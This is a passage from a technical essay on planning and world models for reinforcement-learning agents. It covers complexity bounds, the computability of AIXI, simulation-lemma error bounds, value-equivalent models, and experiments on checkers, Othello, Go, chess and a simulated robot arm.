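Results that assume only P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP are unaffected. Cook notes that it is still unknown whether P equals NP.

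| Result on planning | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method for the 3-SAT process | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time method for two-step look-ahead | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time method when values are weighted sums of features | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Stronger time bound for the same problem | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false |
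| Exponential time for $n\times n$ chess | None | Stands |
| Exponentially many simulator calls | None | Stands |
| No algorithm for partial observability with an infinite horizon | None | Stands |

Brunner and colleagues argue that most bounds based on the old hypothesis need only a small correction. They propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. An algorithm that takes $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps would refute it, but the new algorithms do not, because their exponent grows faster than $n^c$ for every constant $c<1$.

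They also give a rule for translating old results. Suppose a polynomial-time procedure turns every 3-SAT formula of size $s$, counting variables and clauses, into a problem of size about $s^b$. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm can then solve problems of size $N$ in $2^{O(N^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor. Feng and Zhong's process is at most a constant factor larger than the formula, so $b=1$. Finding the best first action in a process for $n$ variables would then take more than $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps in the worst case. Under the old hypothesis, the lower bound would have been $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some constant $\varepsilon$.

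The rule does not directly recover Kane and colleagues' stronger bound, because their construction starts from formulas with at most one solution. Brunner and colleagues also suggest a series of weaker assumptions to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails as well. The history of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to keep these results separate from those that need no assumption.

### What can be computed of an ideal agent

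These difficulties arise even when the environment is finite or stops after a known number of steps. If rewards count forever, finding the exact best action can be impossible in principle. For example, an agent might face two doors, each connected to a different computer program. The agent chooses one door and receives a reward of 1 when that door's program halts, and 0 at every other step. The model is exact and easy to run, because predicting the next reward only requires running the program for one more step.

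With discounting, the best door is the one whose program halts first. No algorithm can choose correctly for every pair of programs, for essentially the same reason that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. But if each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, a reward 44 steps away is worth less than 0.01. An agent that only needs to come within 0.01 of the best value can simulate both programs for 44 steps and choose either door if neither program has halted.

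The same distinction between exact and nearly optimal action appears in the theory of AIXI. Solomonoff's mixture is incomputable, but a computer can approximate it in the limit by running all programs in turn, a little at a time, and adding a program's weight to a total once that program reproduces the data. The total can only increase, and it approaches the probability that the mixture assigns to the data.

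To predict the next symbol, the computer divides one such total by another. The ratio also converges, but it can rise and fall before it settles, and no algorithm can compute in general how close it is to its final value. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit computable.

Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI's exact choice of action is not even limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have equal or nearly equal values. A procedure that always picks the action with the higher current estimate may then switch between them forever, even though both estimates converge.

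A small tolerance solves this problem. Suppose the procedure keeps its current choice until another action appears better by more than $\varepsilon$. Once the estimates have nearly settled, each change raises the true value of the chosen action by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Values are bounded, so only finitely many such changes can occur, and the final action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Leike and Hutter proved that an $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon. This version still offers no guarantee about how long the computer must run before its choice is final.

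Hutter's AIXItl limits running time per step to $t$ and program length to $l$ bits. It considers every program within the length limit as a possible policy, instead of planning with a mixture of models. For any history, each program has to give an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve.

A program could win the competition by overestimating its own value. To prevent this, AIXItl searches through all formal proofs up to a given length before it starts acting, and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate their own value under the universal mixture. This search happens once, and its running time grows exponentially with the maximum proof length. At each step, AIXItl then runs every remaining program for at most $t$ units of time and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

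There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each action takes time of order

$$t\cdot 2^l$$

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within these limits, when programs are compared by value estimates that have such a proof. A program that acts very well may still not be chosen, because it has no short enough proof or because its estimate of its own value is too low.

The horizon doesn't appear in the running time, although a program that looks far ahead may need a large $t$. The running time now grows exponentially with the length of the programs, doubling with each extra bit. If $l$ is 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of ordinary text, and each program runs for a microsecond, choosing a single action takes about 40 million billion years.

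## Which errors in a model cost reward

An agent that learns its model from limited data will get some probabilities wrong, and unlimited planning time doesn't correct them. How much reward the agent loses depends on how far ahead rewards count and on whether the errors affect reward at all. Code length reflects neither factor, so a model can compress the agent's experience very well and still lead to bad actions. A model that is wrong about most things can even lead to the best actions if its errors don't affect reward.

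### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in the environment. It applies to Markov decision processes. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. In every state, the model's expected reward is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then for every policy $\pi$

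$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\text{model}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{true}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

To derive this, let $E$ be the largest error in value in any state. The immediate reward contributes at most $\varepsilon_R$. The misplaced probability contributes at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because the values of two states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The model's values for the next states may themselves be off by $E$, which contributes $\gamma E$. Together,

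$$E\;\le\;\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}+\gamma E$$

and solving for $E$ gives the lemma. The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice because a wrong turn can affect all later rewards, and because the model can take a wrong turn at any step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original bound counts some errors repeatedly. It charges for a new mistake at every step, even for the part of the probability that has already gone astray. After $t$ steps, the model and the environment still agree on at least a share $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability. From this they derived the bound

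$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and proved that it can't be improved. The table gives both bounds for a model with exact rewards and an error of $\delta=0.001$ per step.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

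With a discount of 0.9, the error is less than 1% of the highest possible value. The same model can be off by 9% with a discount of 0.99 and by 50% with 0.999. The original bound is useless in the last row, since no value can be off by more than 10,000.

An agent that plans with the model may lose up to twice the bound for a single policy, because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent chooses. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and nothing afterward. It never breaks on its gentle setting, but breaks with probability 0.002 per step on its rough setting. A model that estimates this probability as 0.001 for both settings is off by only 0.001 on each, but gives them equal value. If the agent picks the rough setting, it gets an expected discounted reward of 9.82 instead of 10 with a discount of 0.9, and 83.5 instead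 of 100 with a discount of 0.99. The loss of 16.5 in the second case is close to the theoretical limit of 18.

### What code length leaves out

The mistake about the machine barely affects compression. The agent's model uses about 1.4 more bits than a perfect model to encode a thousand steps on the gentle setting, and about 0.6 more on the rough one. If the agent also has a camera, encoding a single frame can take far more bits than that.

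A short enough code guarantees good predictions, but the requirement is strict. By Pinsker's inequality, a model that needs $x$ extra bits per step on average misplaces at most a share $\sqrt{x\ln 2/2}$ of the probability. Guaranteeing $\delta\le 0.001$ this way requires $x$ to be below about three millionths of a bit. The simulation lemma also requires this accuracy in every state and for every action, but the code length of the agent's history doesn't measure accuracy for actions the agent has never tried.

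The loss can be much larger when a model is too small to store every pattern. Suppose each camera frame shows a tree moving in the wind and a key on either the left or the right. A model with no rules for predicting them needs 1,000 bits per frame for the tree and one bit for the key. Before each frame, the agent reaches left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 if the key appears there. The reward needs no extra bits, because the action and the frame determine it. The key's position follows a fixed pattern, but the model has room for only this pattern or a rule about leaves that saves 20 bits per frame on the tree.

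| What the model contains | Bits per frame | Reward per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,001 | 0.5 |
| The key's pattern | 1,000 | 1 |
| The rule about leaves | 981 | 0.5 |

A developer who minimises code length will choose the rule about leaves, because it saves 20 bits per frame and the rule about the key saves only one. The agent then has to guess where the key will be and gets half the available reward. Training the model for longer doesn't help, because its code length is already as short as it can get.

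An ideal compressor, with no limit on its size, would not make this mistake. If describing the key's pattern takes 200 bits and saves one bit per frame, including it shortens the total code after 200 frames, so the compressor would include both rules. The example is therefore an objection to compression by models of limited size, which are the only ones anyone can build. A developer could give the key more weight in training, but would then no longer be minimising code length, and would have to know in advance that the key matters.

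### Models built for a purpose

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose training a model for the calculations in which a planner will use it. Many planners evaluate a policy $\pi$ by starting with a rough estimate $v$ of each state's value and improving it repeatedly. One round of improvement replaces the estimate for a state $s$ with

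$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ chooses the action. Repeated often enough, this calculation, known as the Bellman operator, converges to the true value of $\pi$. Given a set of policies and a set of estimates, a model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same result as the environment for every policy and every estimate in those sets.

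A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every outcome. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, a model in which it always leads to a state worth 5 is wrong every time but still gives the right expected value. An agent would also choose every action correctly using a model that predicts the key but shows a blank wall instead of the tree.

There are usually many such models. With 100 states and 4 actions, a model has 39,600 independent transition probabilities, 99 for each of the 400 combinations of state and action. Each value estimate $v$ adds one equation per combination. Suppose the agent always estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of ten features of that state. A model that correctly predicts the expected value of each feature in the next state is also right for every weighted sum of them, so ten equations per combination are enough.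 That gives 4,000 equations for 39,600 unknowns, and unless some true probabilities are zero, infinitely many wrong models satisfy them all. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding more policies and estimates shrinks this set until only the true model is left.

They also prove that the model with the lowest log loss in a limited class may not be value equivalent, even if the class contains a model that is. The choice between the key and the leaves is an example. In experiments on small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they collected data with random actions and trained models of restricted capacity, some to minimize log loss and others for value equivalence. Planning with the models trained for value equivalence generally gave better policies, and the advantage was especially large when capacity was most restricted.

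Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method, value-aware model learning. The method takes a set of possible value functions and trains the model to minimise the worst error that any of them would produce in the planner's calculation. For value functions that change gradually from state to state, this is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability the model has misplaced and how far. Predicting the key on the other side of the room is then a much larger error than predicting it a centimetre from its true position. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the true position, so it treats the two errors alike.

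However, such a model is useful only for the purposes its designers had in mind. The model with the blank wall is useless if the agent's next task is to judge the wind from the movement of the tree. Designers may not even know which policies and value estimates a single task will require, since these depend on what the planner evaluates as it runs. An agent can learn its model and its value estimates together, but the model may then be wrong about a better policy that the planner has not yet evaluated.

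*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) accepts that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. This is hard to apply to a generalist agent because nobody knows its future tasks. The best argument for compressing everything is that nobody has to guess which details will matter. But Jin and colleagues' bounds on reward-free exploration show that a general-purpose model can need far more data than one built for a single reward function. A general-purpose model of limited size also still has to leave something out.

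### When a model ranks policies wrongly

A planner looks for the policy with the highest value in its model, so it tends to select policies that the model overvalues. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy is strictly better than another in the environment but strictly worse in the model.

According to the paper's main theorem, every imperfect model is exploitable unless the policies being considered have the same ranking in the model and the environment, or all have the same value in either one. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. The set of policies must also include some policy that chooses its actions at random, together with all sufficiently similar policies. This condition holds for the set of all policies that depend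 only on the current state, and for the subset of those whose value is within some fixed amount of the best.

The proof considers small changes to a policy, such as going left with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.5. If one of these changes raises the policy's value in the environment but lowers it in the model, then the environment and the model rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, every small change that raises value in one also raises it in the other. In that case, the paper uses the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities to show that the environment and the model rank all policies the same way.

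The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. If the model and the environment rank policies differently, they must disagree about some pair. The theorem adds that at least one pair is strictly reversed, not just tied in one of the rankings. The reversed pair need not include the best policy. A model that swaps the second-best and worst of three doors is exploitable, but an agent that uses it still goes through the best door. A reversal also exists among policies whose value is within 0.01 of the best, but choosing the worse of two such policies lowers the value by at most 0.01.

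A second theorem limits the size of the reversals. It uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate a safe horizon,

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the horizon over which rewards count, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $H$, no policy can be better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the environment but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a model error of $\delta=0.001$, $H$ is about 33 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate only about triples $H$, to 101 steps.

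This is a worst case. In two of the paper's examples, with a discount of 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. An agent can also reduce the effect of errors by planning over a shorter horizon than the one over which its rewards count, and Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that this can be the right choice when data are scarce. But a shorter horizon can cause errors of its own, since an agent that looks only one step ahead may pick the wrong one of two doors even with a perfect model.

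### Whether acting well requires a model

An agent can learn which action to take without learning a separate model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that such an agent's policy still encodes a model of the environment if the agent can achieve enough different goals. The result holds when the environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of at most $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least $1-f$ times the highest possible, where $f$ is its failure rate.

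The proof extracts the model by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with a probability of 0.3. The agent's goal is to push the door 100 times and win a bet on how often it opens. Its first action commits it to betting on either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. If $k$ is 20, a competent agent bets on more than 20, and if $k$ is 40, it bets on at most 40. It switches when $k$ is around 30, which shows that the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives a complete model.

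For a transition with probability $P$, the error of the extracted model is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}$$

With $P=0.3$ and $n=101$, the error is at most 0.065 for an agent that succeeds as often as possible, and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. Longer goals reduce the maximum error, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

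The guarantee is weak for rare events. With $n=101$, the error for the machine that breaks with a probability of 0.002 can be as large as 0.006, three times that probability. Goals would need a depth of about 4,000 to guarantee an error below 0.001, the size of the error that reduced the value by 16.5 points.

Richens and colleagues prove that no such result holds for agents that only have to reach a goal at the next step, because the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. If it prefers door A to door B, A is more likely to lead to the goal, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem about multi-step goals to cover agents that act partly at random and environments they can't fully observe.

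Many agents have only one goal, and their policies reveal much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which policy is best. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $A^S$ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning the best policy gives the observer exactly

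$$\log_2 A^S = S\log_2 A$$

bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state.

With 100 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy takes 200 bits to store. Storing the 39,600 transition probabilities at a modest 10 bits each would take 396,000 bits. An agent can therefore act perfectly for one reward function while its policy reveals only a tiny part of the model. Richens and colleagues can recover a nearly complete model because their agent also has to choose actions for many other goals.

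Neither result implies that an agent with a model will act well. Harwood and colleagues note that an agent with a perfect model could check the result of each action and choose the best, "tractability aside". The 64-bit lock shows how much this qualification can matter. Planning with an extracted model can also produce much worse results than the agent it came from. If each of the model's errors were 0.065 and the discount were 0.9, a planner could lose up to 7.4 of the 10 available points under the tight bound, even though the original agent achieved its goals as often as possible.

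### Bennett's case against the shortest description

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the more radical claim that minimising description length is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimal behaviour. He recommends choosing the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. In his framework, a hypothesis is a set of elements from a finite vocabulary. Its description length is the number of elements in the set, and its weakness is the number of statements in the language that contain all those elements.

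His counterexample uses abstract letters, but if they have the meanings the paper gives most of them elsewhere, it is a puzzle about four-bit strings. The examples are 1111 and 0101. One hypothesis has two elements: the first bit equals the third, and the second equals the fourth. The other has a single element, $z$, which is true only of 1111 and 0101. Both hypotheses fit the examples, and $z$ is shorter. But if a new string begins with 10, the longer hypothesis completes it as 1010, while $z$ allows no completion.

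Bennett proves that the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to generalise if all tasks are equally likely, because each additional statement a hypothesis allows doubles the number of tasks it can solve. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which gives a task whose answers follow no pattern the same probability as a task with a simple rule, whereas the universal prior favours simple environments. Solomonoff's bounds are most useful when the true source has a short program, so they do not conflict with Bennett's theorem. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) develops the idea further and again assumes that all tasks are equally likely.

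The result also depends on how Bennett measures length. The element $z$ counts as one although it combines both parts of the longer hypothesis with the requirement that the second bit be 1. If the vocabulary also had a single element for the two parts together, the weaker hypothesis would be just as short. Bennett wants to avoid AIXI's dependence on a reference machine, but his measure depends on the vocabulary instead. He says that his framework rules out a direct comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, because such a comparison would bring back an interpreter between the agent and the world.

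Bennett's measure also leaves out the length of the data given the hypothesis, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* includes in the total to be minimised. Leaving it out makes no difference in the puzzle, because either hypothesis determines the last two bits of each example from the first two, but it would matter for noisy data that no short rule fits exactly.

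In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Bennett also compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. With 14 of the 16 possible examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered the whole operation in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication, the figures were 46% and 21%. With only 6 examples of addition, they were nearly equal, at 11% and 10%. These results don't depend on all tasks being equally likely. But the experiment doesn't test the compression that Hutter has in mind, because the hypotheses were formulas in propositional logic, and a rule that is short as a computer program, such as addition, can be long as a formula of this kind.

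Each of Bennett's tasks is also a single decision that is either correct or incorrect, so his theorem doesn't cover exploration or planning. It therefore doesn't settle whether compression is necessary or sufficient for good action in reinforcement learning. The example with the key leads to a similar conclusion for models of limited size, without assuming that all tasks are equally likely.

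## Experiments in which the agent is given a perfect model

The rules of a board game are an exact model of what every move does, so a program that has them and still plays badly must be failing at planning. In some robotics experiments, the controller also has a perfect model, because it can try out actions in an exact copy of the simulator in which the robot moves. Results vary widely among agents with perfect models. Some checkers programs never lose, while one simulated robot arm fails more often than it succeeds.

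The rules don't predict which move the opponent will make. Game programs usually assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so they replace the average over percepts in the expectimax formula with a minimum over the opponent's moves.

### Solving checkers and Othello

A game is weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the starting position is known, along with a strategy that achieves it. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*, showing that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The project began in 1989, halted in 1996 because the remaining problem was too hard for the computers of the time, and resumed in 2001. At its peak in 1992, it used more than 200 processors at once.

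Checkers has about $5\times10^{20}$ positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. They calculated the result of every position with one piece, then with two, and so on up to ten, building a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until the relevant lines of play reached the database.

The forward search used alpha-beta pruning, which drops a line of play as soon as it can no longer affect the result. Suppose Black has one move that guarantees a draw and is considering a second. If White has a reply to the second move that also guarantees a draw, the program can ignore White's other replies, because the second move can't be better for Black than the first. With $b$ moves per position and a depth of $d$, pruning reduces the search from $b^d$ positions to $b^{d/2}$ in the best case. For 8 moves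 per position and a depth of 20, this reduces the search from about a billion billion positions to about a billion.

The forward search covered roughly $10^{14}$ positions. The search and the database together covered less than a millionth of all checkers positions, but the work still took years. One position in the database is a forced win that takes 279 moves to demonstrate, counting both players' moves. The rules fully determine that result, but a planner that looked 200 moves ahead could not confirm it.

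Othello is larger, with about $10^{28}$ positions and $10^{58}$ possible games, although *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives its rules in only six numbered lines. It is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa first estimated the results of positions with 36 empty squares and selected a set of them that would prove the draw if the estimates were right. A supercomputer then checked these positions with a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program. Whenever an estimate was wrong, the method selected more positions to check. The resulting player never loses, and it looks up stored results until 36 squares are empty and then searches.

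Even these solutions don't always give the action with the highest expected reward. They guarantee a draw against any opponent, but a riskier move might win more often against a weak one. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. To exploit such mistakes, an agent would need a model of the opponent as well as the rules.

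### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Programs for larger games search only a small part of the tree and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, makes these estimates with a neural network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program the rules but no human games. For any position $s$, the network gives each move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$ and estimates the chance of winning.

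The program plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate found beyond that move so far and $N$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The second term favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After many simulations, it favours the moves it has visited most.

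Silver and colleagues measured the trained network's strength with and without this search. With five seconds of thinking time per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone, always playing its most probable move. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins 75% of games. If the Elo formula held for a gap this large, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the same network with search.

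The network alone was still a strong player, only slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. But its training had also depended on search. The program searched before every move in the 29 million games used to train the final version, and the network learned to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winner of each game. The gap of 2,130 points therefore measures only what search adds during play.

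Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

### Strong chess without search at play time

If a network can learn the results of search, an agent may not need to plan when it acts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest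 predicted chance of winning.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because new games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

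The search took place before training. Stockfish made 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single processor about 8,864 days, or 24 years. In that time, Stockfish could play one side of about 13 million 40-move games at 1.5 seconds per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which presents similar networks, describes this approach as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. If an agent plays enough games, searching once before training may take less computation than searching at every move.

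The network was weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 2,299 for the network and 2,711 for Stockfish, which had 50 milliseconds per legal move. By the usual Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 91% of the points against the network. They also tested the networks of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same method. In the following table, the policy network picks a move directly, while the value network evaluates positions.

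| Chess program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added at least 440 points in each case. Newer networks play better without search than older ones did. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela's BT4 network plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone, after training on games in which the program did search. The strongest engines still search at play time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, which aren't comparable with the Lichess rating.

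These results show that much of the planning for a game can happen in advance, at least when the agent will face many similar positions. They don't show that learning the rules is enough, because the transformer's training data included billions of answers from a planner, which a record of moves and outcomes alone would not have contained.

### A robot arm with a perfect simulator

In chess and Go, the programs stop searching long before the end of the game, but they evaluate the last position they reach with a network trained on game results. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied planners that use a much simpler evaluation, the distance to a target. The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. An expert program needed 16 to 53 control steps to complete each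 of the sixteen main tasks.

The learned world model has two parts. An encoder called V-JEPA 2.1, trained beforehand on video and images, turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A smaller network predicts how these numbers will change after an action. The planner samples 100 sequences of actions, each five control steps long, and uses the model to predict their results. It keeps the best ten and samples new sequences close to them, for a total of three rounds. The robot carries out the first step of the final plan, observes the result and plans again.

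To score a sequence $\mathbf{a}$, the planner looks for the predicted state that comes closest to the target:

$$J(\mathbf{a})=\min_{1\le k\le 5} d\big(\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf{a}),\,z_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here $\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf{a})$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps and $d$ is a distance measure. Lower scores are better. The targets came from an expert's demonstration of the same task from the same starting position, and stayed five or twenty steps ahead of the arm as it progressed.

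Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts the result of every action exactly. They still let the planner look only five steps ahead. With 20 attempts at each of the sixteen tasks, the success rates were:

| Distance of the target | Learned model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 76% | 92% |
| 20 steps | 40% | 41% |

With the simulator as a perfect model, the planner's success rate fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. Of the 320 paired attempts, 165 succeeded only with the nearer target and none succeeded only with the more distant one. The learned model did clearly worse than the simulator at five steps but about as well at twenty. This comparison is inexact because the planner measured distance between image encodings with the learned model, and between the true positions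 of the hand and the objects with the simulator. But the simulator makes no prediction errors, and the planner used the same measure with it for both targets, so neither prediction error nor a change of measure can explain the simulator's lower success rate at twenty steps.

This happens because the score rewards getting closer to the target within five steps, but many tasks require a detour. For example, a gripper may first have to move into position to grasp an object, which can take it further from the target state. Also, when the target is out of reach, good and bad sequences tend to end at similar distances from it. On one task with the learned model, the relative gap between the best and average scores of the random sequences shrank by a factor of twelve when the target moved from five to twenty steps away.

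A planner that looks too few steps ahead can rank random actions above an expert's. In a drawer-closing task with a target twenty steps ahead, the planner compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences and scored about 75% of the random sequences better. When it looked twenty steps ahead with the same learned model, it ranked the expert first every time.

Longer look-ahead also improved control. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, the planner with the real simulator succeeded in 3.8% of attempts when it looked five steps ahead and in 46.3% when it looked twenty steps ahead. Both settings used the same number of simulated steps, because the planner tested a quarter as many sequences when it looked twenty steps ahead. When it tested the original number of sequences at that length, success rose to 55.0%.

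Alrasheed and colleagues tried other remedies with the learned model. In most of these tests the planner received only an image of the completed task, with no intermediate targets.

| Planner with the learned model | Success on sixteen tasks |
|---|---|
| Five steps ahead, no new observations after the first | 23% |
| Five steps ahead, with new observations | 30% |
| Thirty steps ahead, with new observations, same computation | 47% |
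| Thirty steps ahead, with new observations, six times the computation | 52% |
| Five steps ahead, with new observations and subgoals five steps away | 76% |

Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from the expert's demonstration, so the expert had already done the long-term planning. Finding good subgoals without an expert remains an open problem.

Other changes did little or nothing. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted more accurately, but it did not increase the distance at which the five-step planner could reliably recognise expert actions. On three tasks where the planner always failed, testing ten times as many action sequences gave no successes in 60 attempts. The extra sequences were still only five steps long, and the planner ranked them by the same misleading score.

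Decision theory does not prescribe this score. Expectimax adds up rewards until the horizon, so it would accept a detour that leads to success, but even with a perfect model this requires a much larger search. Each control step consists of two actions with four numbers each. If every number could take only two values, there would be $2^8=256$ possibilities per step, about $10^{12}$ sequences of five steps and $10^{72}$ sequences of thirty. The planner tests 300 sequences before each step, so it needs either a good way to judge unfinished plans or a good way to choose which plans to test.

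A trained policy can help with the choice. When Alrasheed and colleagues had a robot policy called π₀ propose eight sequences and the learned model pick one, success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77%. These tests also used subgoals five steps ahead. Picking the best of eight proposals helps little if all of them are bad. On tasks with new objects or movements, the policy succeeded in 2.5% of attempts alone and 6.2% with the model's help.

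### Which uses of planning mattered in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searches like AlphaGo Zero but learns its own model. The model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues turned MuZero's uses of search on and off in eight environments, including video games, simulated bodies and Go on a 9×9 board. They measured performance on a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

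| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; one step of look-ahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| To calculate training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and at play time | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the network better answers to imitate and better experience to learn from. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained strongly from search at play time. Deep search was often unnecessary. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training learned reasonably good policies even for Go and the puzzle game Sokoban.

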